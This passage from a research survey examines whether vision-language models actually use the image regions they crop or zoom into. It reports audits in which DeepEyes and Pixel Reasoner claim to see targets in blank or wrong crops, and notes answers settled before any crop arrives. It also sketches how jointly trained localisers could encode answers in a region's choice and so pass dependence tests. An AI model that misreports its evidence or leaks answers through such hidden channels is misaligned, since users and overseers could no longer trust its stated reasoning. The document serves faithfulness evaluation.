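Random crops and blank images are artificial, so Zhao and colleagues also gave each model its own first crop unchanged. They counted a crop as showing the target if it covered at least 90% of a target's reference box and as missing it if it covered less than 10%, and excluded the rest. DeepEyes's output described the target as visible in 94.1% of the crops that missed it, and Pixel Reasoner's did so in 91.9%. CodeV's output described the target as not visible in 84.1% of the crops that showed it.

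Pixel Reasoner was therefore much worse at rejecting its own misses than at rejecting random crops. This makes sense if its misses tend to land on something that resembles the target, as a box on the red mug does. A random patch of ceiling is easier to recognise as a mistake. FaithTwI's false positive rate also rose, to 18.2%, but that is only four of its 22 misses.

Accuracy is a poor guide here to whether DeepEyes answers from the crop. It scored 50.0% on the replaced crops and 73.9% on its own crops, even though it still answered "yes" nearly every time. The score rose because "yes" was usually correct on its own crops, since the published rates imply that more than 70% of them showed the target.

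Four people then checked the judge's work without knowing which model had written each response or whether the researchers had replaced the crop. Each labelled 192 responses, including 32 that all four labelled, so together they covered 672 different responses. Zhao and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the shared responses, kappa was 0.89 for whether the image showed the target and 0.79 for whether the model claimed to see it. Every disagreement concerned a model's own crop, where the target might be only partly in view.

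On the replaced crops, the judge agreed with the human labels 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. It was slightly lenient on Pixel Reasoner's responses to images without the target, finding false claims in 73.1% of them, compared with 80.8% for human labellers. The samples were small, so this difference is only a few responses.

The judge did much worse at deciding whether a model's own crop showed the target, with a kappa of 0.44, so the results for replaced crops deserve more weight. The human labels on the models' own crops still support the same conclusion, with false claims in 87.2% of DeepEyes's misses and 91.3% of Pixel Reasoner's.

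### What the models did after a miss

The annotators also recorded what each model did when the image did not show the target. In the next table, "wrong region" covers the models' own misses and the random crops, and "blank" covers the grey and black images. "Not noticed" means the model responded as if the target were there.

| Model | Wrong region: not noticed | Wrong region: cropped again | Blank: not noticed | Blank: cropped again |
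|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 90.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 85.3% | 5.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CodeV | 21.2% | 76.2% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| FaithTwI | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

In the remaining cases, the model answered from the original photograph, responded that the question had no answer, or identified the region as wrong and guessed. These cases made up 9.1% of DeepEyes's responses after looking at a wrong region and 8.8% of Pixel Reasoner's.

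CodeV's retries are not evidence that it checked its crops, because it rejects nearly every first crop, whether or not the target is there. The table covers only images without the target, where CodeV appears to notice most misses. When the annotators looked at its responses to crops that contained the target, they found that 84.5% denied that the target was visible. FaithTwI, by contrast, accepted most crops that contained the target and cropped again after most misses.

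A model can notice that it has missed the target and still answer wrongly. After its own misses, FaithTwI cropped again and then declared the question unanswerable in 48.5% of cases. These refusals were mistakes, because the questions in V\* are about objects that are in the photograph. The model gave up in only 4.2% of cases when the researchers replaced its first crop with a random one, and never when they replaced it with a blank image. In those tests the second crop was real and usually showed the target. After the model's own misses, the second crop may well have missed too.

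These labels describe the text a model writes after a crop. As Zhao and colleagues caution, they don't measure the crop's effect on the final answer. For example, CodeV can write that the target isn't visible in one crop and then take its answer from the next. DeepEyes can write that the target is visible in a black image and then answer correctly from the photograph.

### Answers written before the crop arrives

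DeepEyes may report absent targets as visible because it has already chosen an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that it often gave an answer before requesting a crop. In response to a question about the colour of a cart, it described the cart as green, with a green body and green handles, and chose the option "green" before requesting to zoom in.

To count such cases, the researchers had the judge read everything each model wrote before its first crop and decide whether the text stated or clearly implied an answer. In a separate session, the judge compared that answer with the final one. DeepEyes gave an early answer to 88.0% of questions and kept it in 95.2% of those cases. So for 83.7% of all questions, it had stated or implied its final answer before it received any crop.

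DeepEyes had the full photograph when it described the green cart, and it answers most V\* questions correctly without any crops. Many of its early answers must therefore be right, and a good crop should leave those unchanged, so the 95.2% figure doesn't show that DeepEyes ignores its crops. The rate at which good crops correct wrong early answers would be more informative.

The early answers could be a simple explanation for DeepEyes's false claims. Once the model has written that the cart is green, "the crop shows a green cart" is the natural continuation, even when the crop is black.

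This explanation doesn't extend to the other models. Pixel Reasoner stated an early answer on only 21.8% of questions. It requested a crop on only about three quarters of V\* questions, so early answers could be somewhat more common among the runs in the audit. Even if every early answer had led to a false claim, they would account for at most about half of its false claims on random crops and less than a third of those on blank images. CodeV stated an early answer on 8.2% of questions, and its typical error is to deny seeing a target that is in plain view. A model that had already settled on "green" would be expected to make the opposite error and claim that it saw the cart.

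## Answering from the region alone

DeepEyes can name the colour of a cart before it receives the crop because it already has the full photograph. Region-only answering prevents this by giving the decoder only the question and the crop. In the office example, a decoder given only the crop of the red mug can answer "red", guess, or reply that the far desk isn't visible.

Giving the decoder only the cropped region has two uses. In a working system, it lets a user see every pixel the decoder had by looking at the crop. It also helps test whether a region is sufficient, because if the decoder answers correctly and could not have guessed, the crop contained enough information. This doesn't show that the original model, which also had the full photograph, took its answer from the crop.

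### Crops passed to a fixed answerer

In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from 80 scientific papers. Annotators first marked complete units on each page, such as a figure with its caption or a table with its title and notes. Experts then wrote 1,623 questions, each answerable from one or more of these units alone. The model under test receives the page or pages containing the evidence and draws boxes around it. A program crops the boxed regions and passes them, with the question, to Qwen3.5-27B, which writes the answer. Qwen3.5-27B answers for every model tested, so differences in accuracy come from the boxes.

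Qwen3.5-27B answered 77.0% of the questions correctly with the reference regions and 52.8% with the best set of predicted crops, which came from a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.6V-Flash. The effect of restricting a model to its own regions is clearest when Qwen3.5-27B both selects the regions and answers the questions. It scored 69.7% with the full page and 51.3% with only the regions it had boxed. Nearly all its boxes had valid coordinates, so most of the loss must come from where it put them.

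Given only the reference regions, the model still answered 23% of the questions wrong, although experts had checked that these regions were sufficient. When other models answered from the same regions, accuracy ranged from 64.1% for InternVL3-38B to 85.2% for GPT-5.2. A wrong answer in a region-only test can therefore result from a weak answering model as well as from a poor region.

Yu and colleagues tested 14 models as localisers and found a correlation of 0.98 between a model's mean IoU and the accuracy of the answers from its crops. A strong correlation is expected because the answerer receives only the crops. The scoring also contributes slightly, because a box too small to crop has almost no overlap with the reference and is also counted as a wrong answer.

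Each of the 14 points is an average over the whole benchmark, so the correlation is little guide to any single answer. Suppose a question asks which method a dashed line represents, and the reference region is a plot 500 pixels tall with a 60-pixel legend beneath it. A box around the plot alone has an IoU of 0.89, but the question can't be answered without the legend. A loose box around the plot, the legend and a neighbouring paragraph might have an IoU of 0.5 and still be enough to answer it. Leaving out a caption or table note can cause the same problem, since a column of numbers may be meaningless without the note that gives its units.

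A smaller experiment shows how much a region's boundaries can matter when its location is right. On 300 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.3% when given the reference regions and 86.0% when given the blocks from layout software that overlapped them. Some of that 13-answer difference may come from other faults in the software's output.

The correlation also doesn't show how the 14 models answer when they have the full page. Kimi-K2.5 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly with it, but its boxes had a mean IoU of 7.2%, and the fixed answerer got only 7.5% right from its crops. Kimi-K2.5 must have been able to read the evidence on most pages, even though its boxes marked the location of that evidence very poorly.

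### Scoring crops for relevance and sufficiency

The same idea can be applied to crop-and-zoom models after they have answered. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, took the crops that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner had requested on V\* and gave them to an outside model, GPT-4o. They calculated two scores from its responses, where V stands for the crops and A for the model's answer:

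- Relevance, Rel(V, A), is 1 if GPT-4o judges that the crops support every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Sufficiency, Suf(V), is 1 if GPT-4o, working from the crops without seeing the model's answer, answers the question correctly, and 0 otherwise.

In the office example, a crop of the red mug is relevant to the answer "red" but insufficient, because the right answer is "blue". A crop of the blue mug is sufficient, but it isn't relevant if the model answered "white". GPT-4o judged each case five times, and the majority verdict determined the score.

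| | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 26.2% |
| Relevance, human labels | 53.5% | 37.2% |
| Sufficiency, GPT-4o | 59.4% | 41.0% |
| Sufficiency, human labels | 56.5% | 43.7% |
| Model's own accuracy when it cropped | 89.0% | 87.4% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on about 90% of individual cases for relevance (kappa 0.80) and 91% for sufficiency (kappa 0.81). Despite this good agreement, it scored Pixel Reasoner's relevance 11 points too low. The scores also changed with GPT-4o's settings. When Liu and colleagues made its sampling slightly more random, Pixel Reasoner's sufficiency rose from 41.0% to 52.5%. DeepEyes scored higher than Pixel Reasoner in every variant, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

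Both models were right far more often than their crops were sufficient. Pixel Reasoner answered 160 of 183 questions correctly, but human annotators found its crops sufficient on only 80. At least 80 correct answers, or 44% of the 183, therefore came with an insufficient crop, and the model must have used something besides the crop to reach them. This share is close to the minimum of 43% implied by Rodriguez and Rohrbach's overlap scores for the same model, although those scores measure box overlap rather than whether the question can be answered from the crop.

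DeepEyes's crops were sufficient to answer 85.4% of questions about one object's attributes but only 19.4% of questions about how two objects are arranged. Its crops covered an average of 0.7% of the image, and a crop that small will rarely show both objects.

Liu and colleagues call the two scores measures of faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they are closer to measures of plausibility. If a model gets "blue" from the full photograph and then crops the blue mug, the crop is both relevant and sufficient, even though the answer doesn't depend on it. The team also replaced the crops to test whether the answer depends on them, which a later section covers.

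### When the choice of region carries the answer

Showing the model only the cropped region does not guarantee that its answer rests on evidence in the crop. The choice of region can reveal the answer, the decoder can answer from its language prior when the crop is uninformative, and the crop can lack context needed to answer the question.

The localiser chooses the region after processing the question and the whole image, so it may already have computed the answer. If developers train a localiser and a region-only decoder together and reward only correct answers to questions such as "Is there a mug in this room?", training could produce a code in which a patch of carpet means "yes" and a patch of ceiling means "no". The decoder would then answer correctly from crops that show no mug. Swapping the crops would change the answer, so the system would pass a test of dependence on the region,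 even though a user looking at the carpet would see no evidence for "yes".

A fixed answerer such as the one in *SciEGQA* can't learn a private code with the localiser, but the choice of region can still leak the answer. If the question asks which method in a table scored highest, the localiser could box only the winning row, and the answerer would name the only method it could see. The answer would be right, but the crop would not show that the other methods scored lower.

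Two medical studies suggest that models can infer answers from a region's position and size. In both, the region comes with the question, so no localiser chooses it. *Localized Questions in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) uses retinal photographs, images of robotic surgery and frames from cataract surgery videos. For the two surgical datasets, a program placed rectangles at random, and the question was whether a certain instrument was in the rectangle. The answer was "yes" if the rectangle contained even one pixel of the instrument.

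Tascon-Morales and colleagues gave one model only the region, blacking out the rest of the image but leaving the region's position and size visible. On the cataract images, this model did almost as well as one that could use the full image. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, was 0.901, compared with 0.914. The researchers attribute the similar performance partly to location. An eye retractor, for example, usually appears at the top or bottom of the frame, so a region's position is a clue to whether it contains one. Size could be another clue, since a larger rectangle is more likely to include at least one pixel of the object.

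In *Targeted Visual Prompting for Medical Visual Question Answering* (2024), the same three researchers added the opposite condition, in which the model sees the surroundings but not the contents of the region. They trained a separate model with a language-model decoder for each kind of input. The table gives the accuracy on questions about regions.

| What the model received | Retinal photographs | Robotic surgery | Cataract surgery |
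|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, region not indicated | 57.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Region only | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Surroundings only, region hidden | 88.1% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Marked full image and separate crop | 90.3% | 92.6% | 95.5% |

The model that could not see inside the region beat the model that could see only the region on all three datasets. Tascon-Morales and colleagues suspect that region size and location correlate with the answers. In the retinal dataset, for instance, images with many signs of disease often had smaller regions, and the answer for those regions tended to be "no". In the cataract images, regions with a "yes" answer clustered in one area, and the mistakes of the model that could not see inside the region also clustered.

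Some of the success comes from reasonable inference from the surroundings. If a region contains only the tip of an instrument, the model can identify the tip from the rest of the instrument, which is visible outside the region. The experiment doesn't separate this from reliance on the region's position and size. A stricter control would give the model only the region's outline on a blank image. Any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the outline.

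These results show that a region can carry information beyond its contents. A system that pastes the crop into its original position, or sends its coordinates, also gives the decoder the region's position, which may correlate with the answer. Even a crop with no coordinates can reveal the shape of the box. Because a dataset supplied the regions, the results don't show that crop-and-zoom models leak answers through their boxes.

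Liu and colleagues' sufficiency score has this weakness because GPT-4o received each crop's coordinates along with its pixels. One V\* question asks whether a cyclist is to the left or right of a sculpture. If the crop shows only the cyclist, coordinates near the left edge of the photograph make "left" a good guess.

### Guessing from an uninformative crop

A region-only decoder still has its language prior. If the crop shows a blank wall and the question is about the colour of a banana, the decoder can answer "yellow" and be right. The risk of a correct answer coming from the prior is greatest when the question has few possible answers. On the two surgical datasets, half the answers were "yes", so a model that learned nothing could score 50% by always answering "yes".

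The questions in *SciEGQA* are much harder to guess. Qwen3.5-27B answered 5.1% correctly with crops from InternVL3-38B, whose boxes had a mean IoU of only 5.2%. Questions without a usable crop automatically counted as wrong, which lowers this figure somewhat, but 89% of the boxes had valid coordinates. Guessing can therefore explain only a small part of the 52.8% that Qwen3.5-27B reached with the best crops.

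Liu and colleagues tried to discourage guessing by telling GPT-4o to use only the crops and their coordinates, and to reply "I don't know" when these were not enough, but it may still have guessed sometimes. On the questions about two objects, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o answered correctly from DeepEyes's crops in 13 of 67 cases, while the human annotators found the crops sufficient in only seven. The extra correct answers could be lucky guesses, or GPT-4o could have inferred them from the coordinates.

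A simple control is to ask the same decoder the same questions with blank crops in place of the real ones. The drop in accuracy estimates how much the real crops contributed. If a decoder scores 60% with real crops and 50% with blank ones, it could get most of its correct answers without the region.

### When the crop leaves out context

A crop can contain the right object but leave out details needed to answer the question. In the 2023 medical study, the model given only the region had difficulty telling similar instruments apart. For bipolar forceps, its AUC was 0.798, compared with 0.880 for the model that processed the whole image before narrowing to the region. The tips of two kinds of forceps can look nearly identical, and the part that distinguishes them may lie outside the region.

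*LOCI* includes an example of a reference box that is too small. The question about the cyclist and the sculpture requires both to be visible, but the benchmark's box contains only the cyclist. The system chose a wider crop that included both. That crop scored zero for recall because its IoU with the benchmark's box was below even the lenient 5% threshold. In another case, the benchmark has separate boxes for a ladder and a horse-drawn carriage, and a single crop that covered both also scored zero.

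In *LOCI*, the share of reference boxes that the system's crops matched rose from 60% to 69% as it made more attempts, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 89% to over 92%. Many of the right answers must still have come with crops that failed to match every reference box. The system also kept the full photograph, so those answers don't prove that all the failed crops were sufficient, though the examples show that some were.

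A failed region-only test is hard to interpret because the crop leaves out context. A model with the full photograph may use a tight crop to read a detail and the photograph to work out where the object is. A decoder given only the crop would then fail, even though the crop contributed to the original answer and may have been necessary for it. In the office question, a close-up of the blue mug shows its colour but not which desk it is on.

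### Judging a crop without the localiser's text

A sufficiency test can also go wrong when the judge is given something besides the crop. *LOCI* tested this with a system that uses one model as both localiser and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The localiser proposes crops, and the critic decides whether they show enough to answer the question. If they don't, the critic gives feedback for another attempt. Once the critic approves, the localiser writes the answer with the full photograph still available, so it is not answering from the region alone.

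The critic normally does not receive the localiser's reasoning. In one comparison on V\*, the developers gave it that reasoning as well. All four results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No localiser or critic | 83.8% |
| Localiser only | 89.2% |
| Localiser and critic, critic reads the localiser's text | 87.2% |
| Localiser and critic, critic does not read the text | 92.7% |

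V\* has 191 questions, so hiding the text from the critic led to about ten more correct answers. The critic with access to the text did slightly worse than no critic, but the difference was only about four answers and could be due to chance.

The localiser's text can mislead the critic. In one example, the question concerned a broom and a blue folded chair, but the crop showed only pavement. The localiser's text nevertheless described the crop as successful and the chair as clearly visible, and the critic approved it. The critic had itself suggested the coordinates for this crop, which may have made approval more likely. Without the localiser's text, the critic rejected the empty crops until the system found both objects.

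In another case, the system had to find a trash can and name its colour. The localiser cropped a green door or pedestal, described it as a trash can and called it dark green. The critic that was given this description accepted the crop, and the system answered "green". The critic that was not given the description rejected each crop until the ninth attempt, when the system found the real trash can, which was black or dark grey.

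The critic can still make mistakes when the text is hidden. In a street scene, it accepted a dark box that resembled the pillar box in the question, based on the pixels alone. It could also be too strict. When the developers gave it crops of the reference boxes mixed with three random crops, it rejected all of them in 34% of cases. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, since a reference box can be too tight to answer from. When it had to choose at least one crop, more than 99% of its choices were correct.

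Anyone who uses a model to score crops faces the same problem. Liu and colleagues' relevance judge must be given the answer to decide whether the crop supports it, so a confident but wrong answer could in principle make the judge more likely to approve the crop. This does not appear to have happened much, since GPT-4o approved fewer crops than the human annotators did. The sufficiency judge avoids this risk because it is not given the model's answer.

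### Using the fit between crop and answer

A crop that fits the answer may be useful as a warning signal even if it isn't the source of the answer. The filter that Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained to withhold doubtful answers combines its scores for correctness, for the location of the crops and for the fit between crops and answer into a single confidence score c:

c = 0.6 × c_correct + 0.3 × c_location + 0.1 × c_fit

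The system withholds the answer if c is below a threshold. The filter processes the question, the full image, the model's reasoning and the crops, so its input is not limited to the region.

To train the fit score, Rodriguez and Rohrbach used another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to label whether the crop matched the final reasoning and answer. The label was automatically 0 if the crops missed the relevant objects. People who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 92% of them.

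The researchers then trained versions of the filter without some of the scores. They measured coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit. The figures are for answers from Pixel Reasoner, averaged over five benchmarks and error limits from 1% to 30%.

| Scores in the filter | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 24.1% |
| Correctness and fit | 25.2% |
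| Correctness and location | 27.0% |
| Correctness, location and fit | 27.0% |

The fit score raised coverage by about one point when the filter had no location score and made no difference otherwise. Part of that one-point gain may also come from location, because a crop in the wrong place could never receive a positive label for fit. Most of the benefit came from checking whether the model had cropped the right objects.

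The full filter was also useful when the researchers fixed the threshold in advance. They scored a right answer as one point, a wrong answer as minus two and a withheld answer as zero. On answers from o3, the full filter averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions across the five benchmarks, compared with 6.6 for a filter trained only on correctness. In one example, a user asked about an object in the foreground of a photograph, but o3's crop showed a can in the background. The full filter withheld the answer, while the other filter let it through.

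How well an answer fits its crop is a weak signal by itself because a wrong answer can match its crop perfectly. In *LOCI*'s example, "green" accurately described the crop, but the crop did not show a trash can. A location score is designed to catch this mistake.

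## Blurring or hiding the evidence in the image

This experiment reverses region-only answering by hiding the evidence and keeping the rest of the image. In the office photograph, the experimenter blurs or blacks out the blue mug on the far desk and asks the question again. Because the edit changes the photograph itself, a crop of the far desk won't show the mug clearly either. If the model still answers "blue" with the same confidence, it did not need a clear view of that mug.

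### Three runs for each question

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, set out what such an experiment should find if an answer rests on the right evidence. Most VQA models of that period received an image as a list of up to 100 vectors, one for each object that a detector had found, so the researchers could remove an object by leaving out its vector. They ran every question three times: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only irrelevant ones. A question passes if

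a_all = a_rel and a_all ≠ a_irrel

where the three terms are the model's answers in the three runs. They call this property faithful and plausible visual grounding (FPVG). It is plausible because the dataset's annotations determine which objects are relevant, and faithful because the model's answers must respond to those objects.

For the question about the mug on the far desk, the relevant objects are that mug and that desk. The irrelevant objects include the red mug nearer the camera.

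| All objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | "Blue" | "Red" | Pass | The answer came from the far mug |
| "Green" | "Green" | "Red" | Pass | The model misread the far mug's colour |
| "Red" | "Blue" | "Red" | Fail | The answer came from the near mug |
| "Blue" | "White" | "White" | Fail | The model needed something else in the room |
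| "White" | "White" | "White" | Fail | The answer came from the language prior |

A pass doesn't require a correct answer, as the second row shows. The last row shows why the third run is necessary. A model that ignores the image always keeps its answer when only the relevant objects remain, so it would pass without that run. When Reich and colleagues dropped the third run, the pass rate for UpDn, an attention-based model from 2018, rose from about 18% to 78% on one dataset. So on roughly 60% of the questions, UpDn gave the same answer whether it was given all the objects, only the relevant ones or only the irrelevant ones.

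Pass rates were low across the ten systems tested on GQA, from 23% to 36%, and more accurate systems did not consistently pass more often. OSCAR+, the most accurate, answered 70% of the questions correctly but passed on only 26%. When shown only irrelevant objects, it still answered 50% correctly. VLR, which looks up its answer in a structured description of the scene, had the highest pass rate but answered only 57% correctly.

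When common answers in training were no longer common in the test, UpDn's accuracy fell from about 57% to 44% on questions that passed and from 53% to 30% on questions that failed. The larger drop on failed questions fits the idea that models had relied on learned guesses, although those questions may also have been harder.

The measure depends on complete annotations. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a footballer's jersey. If the annotation lists only one player, teammates in the same jersey stay in the irrelevant set, and a model that identifies jersey colours perfectly will fail. A second blue mug in the office would have the same effect.

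### Blurring one region

Current models process pixels or patches rather than a list of objects, so experimenters have to alter the picture. Zhang (2026) did this in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* with six models: three from the Qwen family, two from the LLaVA family, and Idefics3-8B. A parser takes the main noun phrase from the question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?" The detector Grounding DINO draws a box around the matching object, and a segmentation model traces its outline. A program then blurs the traced area, or the whole image if the detector finds nothing with enough confidence.

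The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) compares the model's probabilities for its next token before and after the blur:

VSI = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / p′(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the original image and p′(t) its probability with the blurred one. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang counts a question as insensitive if its index is below 0.05.

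Suppose the model gives "blue" 90% and "white" 10% before the blur. If "blue" falls to 80% and "white" rises to 20%, the index, using natural logarithms, is about 0.04, which counts as insensitive. If "blue" falls to 60%, the index is 0.23, although the model still answers "blue". The index can also miss a change of answer when two options are almost tied.

Across three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The share was usually lowest on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph, and highest on HallusionBench, which includes charts and diagrams. These figures also depend on the threshold. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of a 200-question sample fell below 0.05, but only 24.5% below 0.01.

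A low index could mean that the model ignores images altogether, so Zhang also blurred the whole image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, 83 questions (41.5%) were insensitive to the regional blur, but only 12 (6.0%) were insensitive to the whole-image blur. For at least 71 of the 83 questions, then, the model's output depended on the image but hardly at all on a clear view of the marked object.

This doesn't establish that the model took its answer from the surroundings. Blurring the whole image also removes far more detail, so the model may have become less certain only because it could not make out the scene.

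### Where the blur lands

In this experiment, an outside detector chooses which region to blur, and it can choose one that is irrelevant to the question. About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that isn't in the photograph. Yet the detector returned a box for more than 97% of the questions, so for most absent objects it must have marked something else. Blurring an unrelated object should not change a correct "no".

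This weakens the comparison for Qwen3-VL-8B. Half of its 200 questions came from POPE and half from MMVP, a benchmark about visual details that image encoders tend to confuse. If the POPE half was typical, around 50 of its questions were about absent objects. In the worst case, all 50 would be among the 83 insensitive questions. That would leave more than 30, so the model still seems to have answered without using the marked object fairly often, but perhaps less than 42% of the time.

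The same problem affects the agreement across models. Zhang ranked the questions by index for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.40 across all pairs of models, with 0.55 on POPE and just over 0.3 on the other two benchmarks. Pairs from different model families averaged 0.37. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is largely a property of the question rather than of the individual model. That may be right, since some scenes make an object's presence obvious. But every model received the same blurred regions, so a misplaced blur would make a question look insensitive for all of them.

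A low index did not reliably predict a wrong answer. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. But on MMVP, it got 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth.

Zhang tested each model on each benchmark, for 18 combinations, and measured how often a wrong answer had a lower index than a right one. Chance would give 50%. The regional index scored between 42% and 59%, and fell below chance in nine combinations. The model's confidence was the best signal in ten combinations, a mixture that included some version of the index was best in seven, and the whole-image index alone was best in one.

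The strongest results came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice questions, where the whole-image index scored 85% for mathematics and 87% for science. Those scores come from only 34 and 46 questions, and the mathematics score for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 29%, well below chance.

A better choice of region may help. *VAUQ* (2026) reports a related test on a dataset in which annotators had boxed the evidence. Comparing a model's output with and without the boxed region predicted its errors better than comparing its output on the full image with its output on a blank one.

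Annotated regions also lead to a very different result on questions about small details. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026, *Look at Where You Think*) covered either the annotated evidence in high-resolution images or an area of equal size elsewhere. Covering the evidence lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 22.1 percentage points more than covering the other area, and the difference was larger when the evidence was smaller. A model may be able to guess from the rest of a street scene that there is a car in it, but it can't work out the number on a distant bus that way. How much a model depends on a region therefore varies with the question as well as with the model.

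### Context and the language prior

If a model gives the same answer after an object is hidden, that answer can come from its language prior or from the rest of the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) separated the two by hiding objects in one run and removing the whole image in another.

They used only POPE questions whose object was in the photograph, which avoids the problem of absent objects. They blacked out the object's own pixels in one version, blacked out the whole box around the object in another, and had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated in a third. The table gives the share of questions each model answered "yes".

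| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves an object-shaped hole. A spoon-shaped hole beside a bowl of soup is still good evidence for answering "yes", whether for a person or a model. Blacking out the box also removes the outline and some of the surroundings, and the "yes" answers fell further for every model. Zhang's blur also follows the object's outline, so a blurred object may remain recognisable from its shape and colour.

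Replacing the object is a stricter test because the correct answer becomes "no". "Yes" answers fell sharply but did not disappear. Some of the remaining ones are clearly mistakes, but others may be correct if the photograph contains a second copy of the object that the edit missed.

Without any image, accuracy fell close to chance for all seven models. This doesn't rule out a language prior, because always answering "yes" would also score about 50%. Lan and colleagues therefore calculated the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Without an image, the difference was close to zero, so the wording of the question alone barely favoured "yes". When the object was blacked out or replaced, the difference was still clearly positive, so the extra support for "yes" must have come from the image, through either the rest of the scene or traces of the object.

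A question-only run serves the same purpose in the office example. Suppose the model answers "blue" both before and after the experimenter hides the far mug. If it answers "white" to the question alone, something else in the photograph must have suggested "blue", perhaps a matching saucer or a reflection. If it answers "blue" to the question alone, the prior was enough to produce the answer, though the model may still have used the mug when it was visible.

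Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also looked for guesses. They blurred whole images at seven increasing strengths, until object outlines were no longer distinguishable, and counted the answers that never changed. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, these made up 28.7% of answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 32.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 48.1% for a LLaVA model. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating and kept answering "hay", though the correct answer was "grains". As the blur grew, its explanation moved from describing the picture to the general fact that cows eat hay.

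These shares are much higher than the 6% that Zhang found with whole-image blur, but the two studies measure different things. A printed answer can stay the same even when the probabilities behind it change a lot. The studies also use different models and benchmarks.

An unchanged answer need not be a guess about the scene either. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Zhou and colleagues take the high accuracy of the unchanged answers as evidence that the benchmark rewards answers that are insensitive to visual detail. But a model that read the original images well and answered "no" whenever it could not see an object would produce similar numbers, because all its original "no" answers would stay the same and most would be right.

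### Damaged images as unusual inputs

Blurred patches and black boxes are rare in ordinary photographs, so a model may respond to the damage itself. *Do Not Leave a Gap (2026)* reports that blurring or masking the chickens in a scene near a fence led a model to describe dogs or cows. Someone who simply counted changed answers would take this as proof that the model had used the chickens. The loss of evidence probably contributed to the change, but the strange patch did too.

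The kind of damage can matter as much as the amount. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the possible answers, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of images that were three-quarters noise and 9% of images that were three-quarters black, but never when there was no image. Qwen3-VL-32B behaved almost identically. A question-only run is therefore an imperfect measure of the language prior, because the situation is unfamiliar and the model might be expected to decline to answer.

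The best safeguard is to do equal damage to an irrelevant part of the image, as Wang, Wu and Wang did with medical images in *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026). They measured how much the model's preference for its original answer weakened when a mask covered the region named in the question, then subtracted the weakening caused by a random mask of the same area. If hiding the evidence lowers the preference by 3 units and hiding a random patch lowers it by 1, only the remaining 2 count as a response to the evidence. For questions about the whole image, they averaged over six kinds of damage, including blur, noise and swapping in another image, so that the result didn't depend on one kind alone.

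Researchers can also leave the pixels intact and remove image tokens, the vectors that represent patches of the picture, after the encoder has processed them. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B answered 60.7% of questions correctly with only the tokens inside the evidence box, 60.1% with all the image tokens, and 38.0% with other tokens covering an equal area. This method avoids adding black shapes or blurred patches, but it hides the evidence less completely because encoders mix information between patches. A token from the desk may already carry some information about the mug. Lan and colleagues raise this as a caveat to their finding that removing a random 75% of image tokens lowered two models' POPE scores by only about three points.

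### How much text and image each contribute

The experiments so far hide one thing at a time. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) instead masked many combinations of words and image patches and calculated how much each part contributed to the output. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. A part's value is the average change in the output's probability when that part is added, taken over all combinations of the other parts. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so they used a sample.

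In a simplified case, the whole question is one part and the whole photograph is another. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 5% with neither part, 5% with the photograph alone, 15% with the question alone and 90% with both. Adding the question first raises the probability by 10 points, and adding it second raises it by 85, an average of 47.5. Adding the photograph first raises it by 0 points, and adding it second raises it by 75, an average of 37.5. The text share is 47.5 / (47.5 + 37.5), or 56%, and the image share is 44%.

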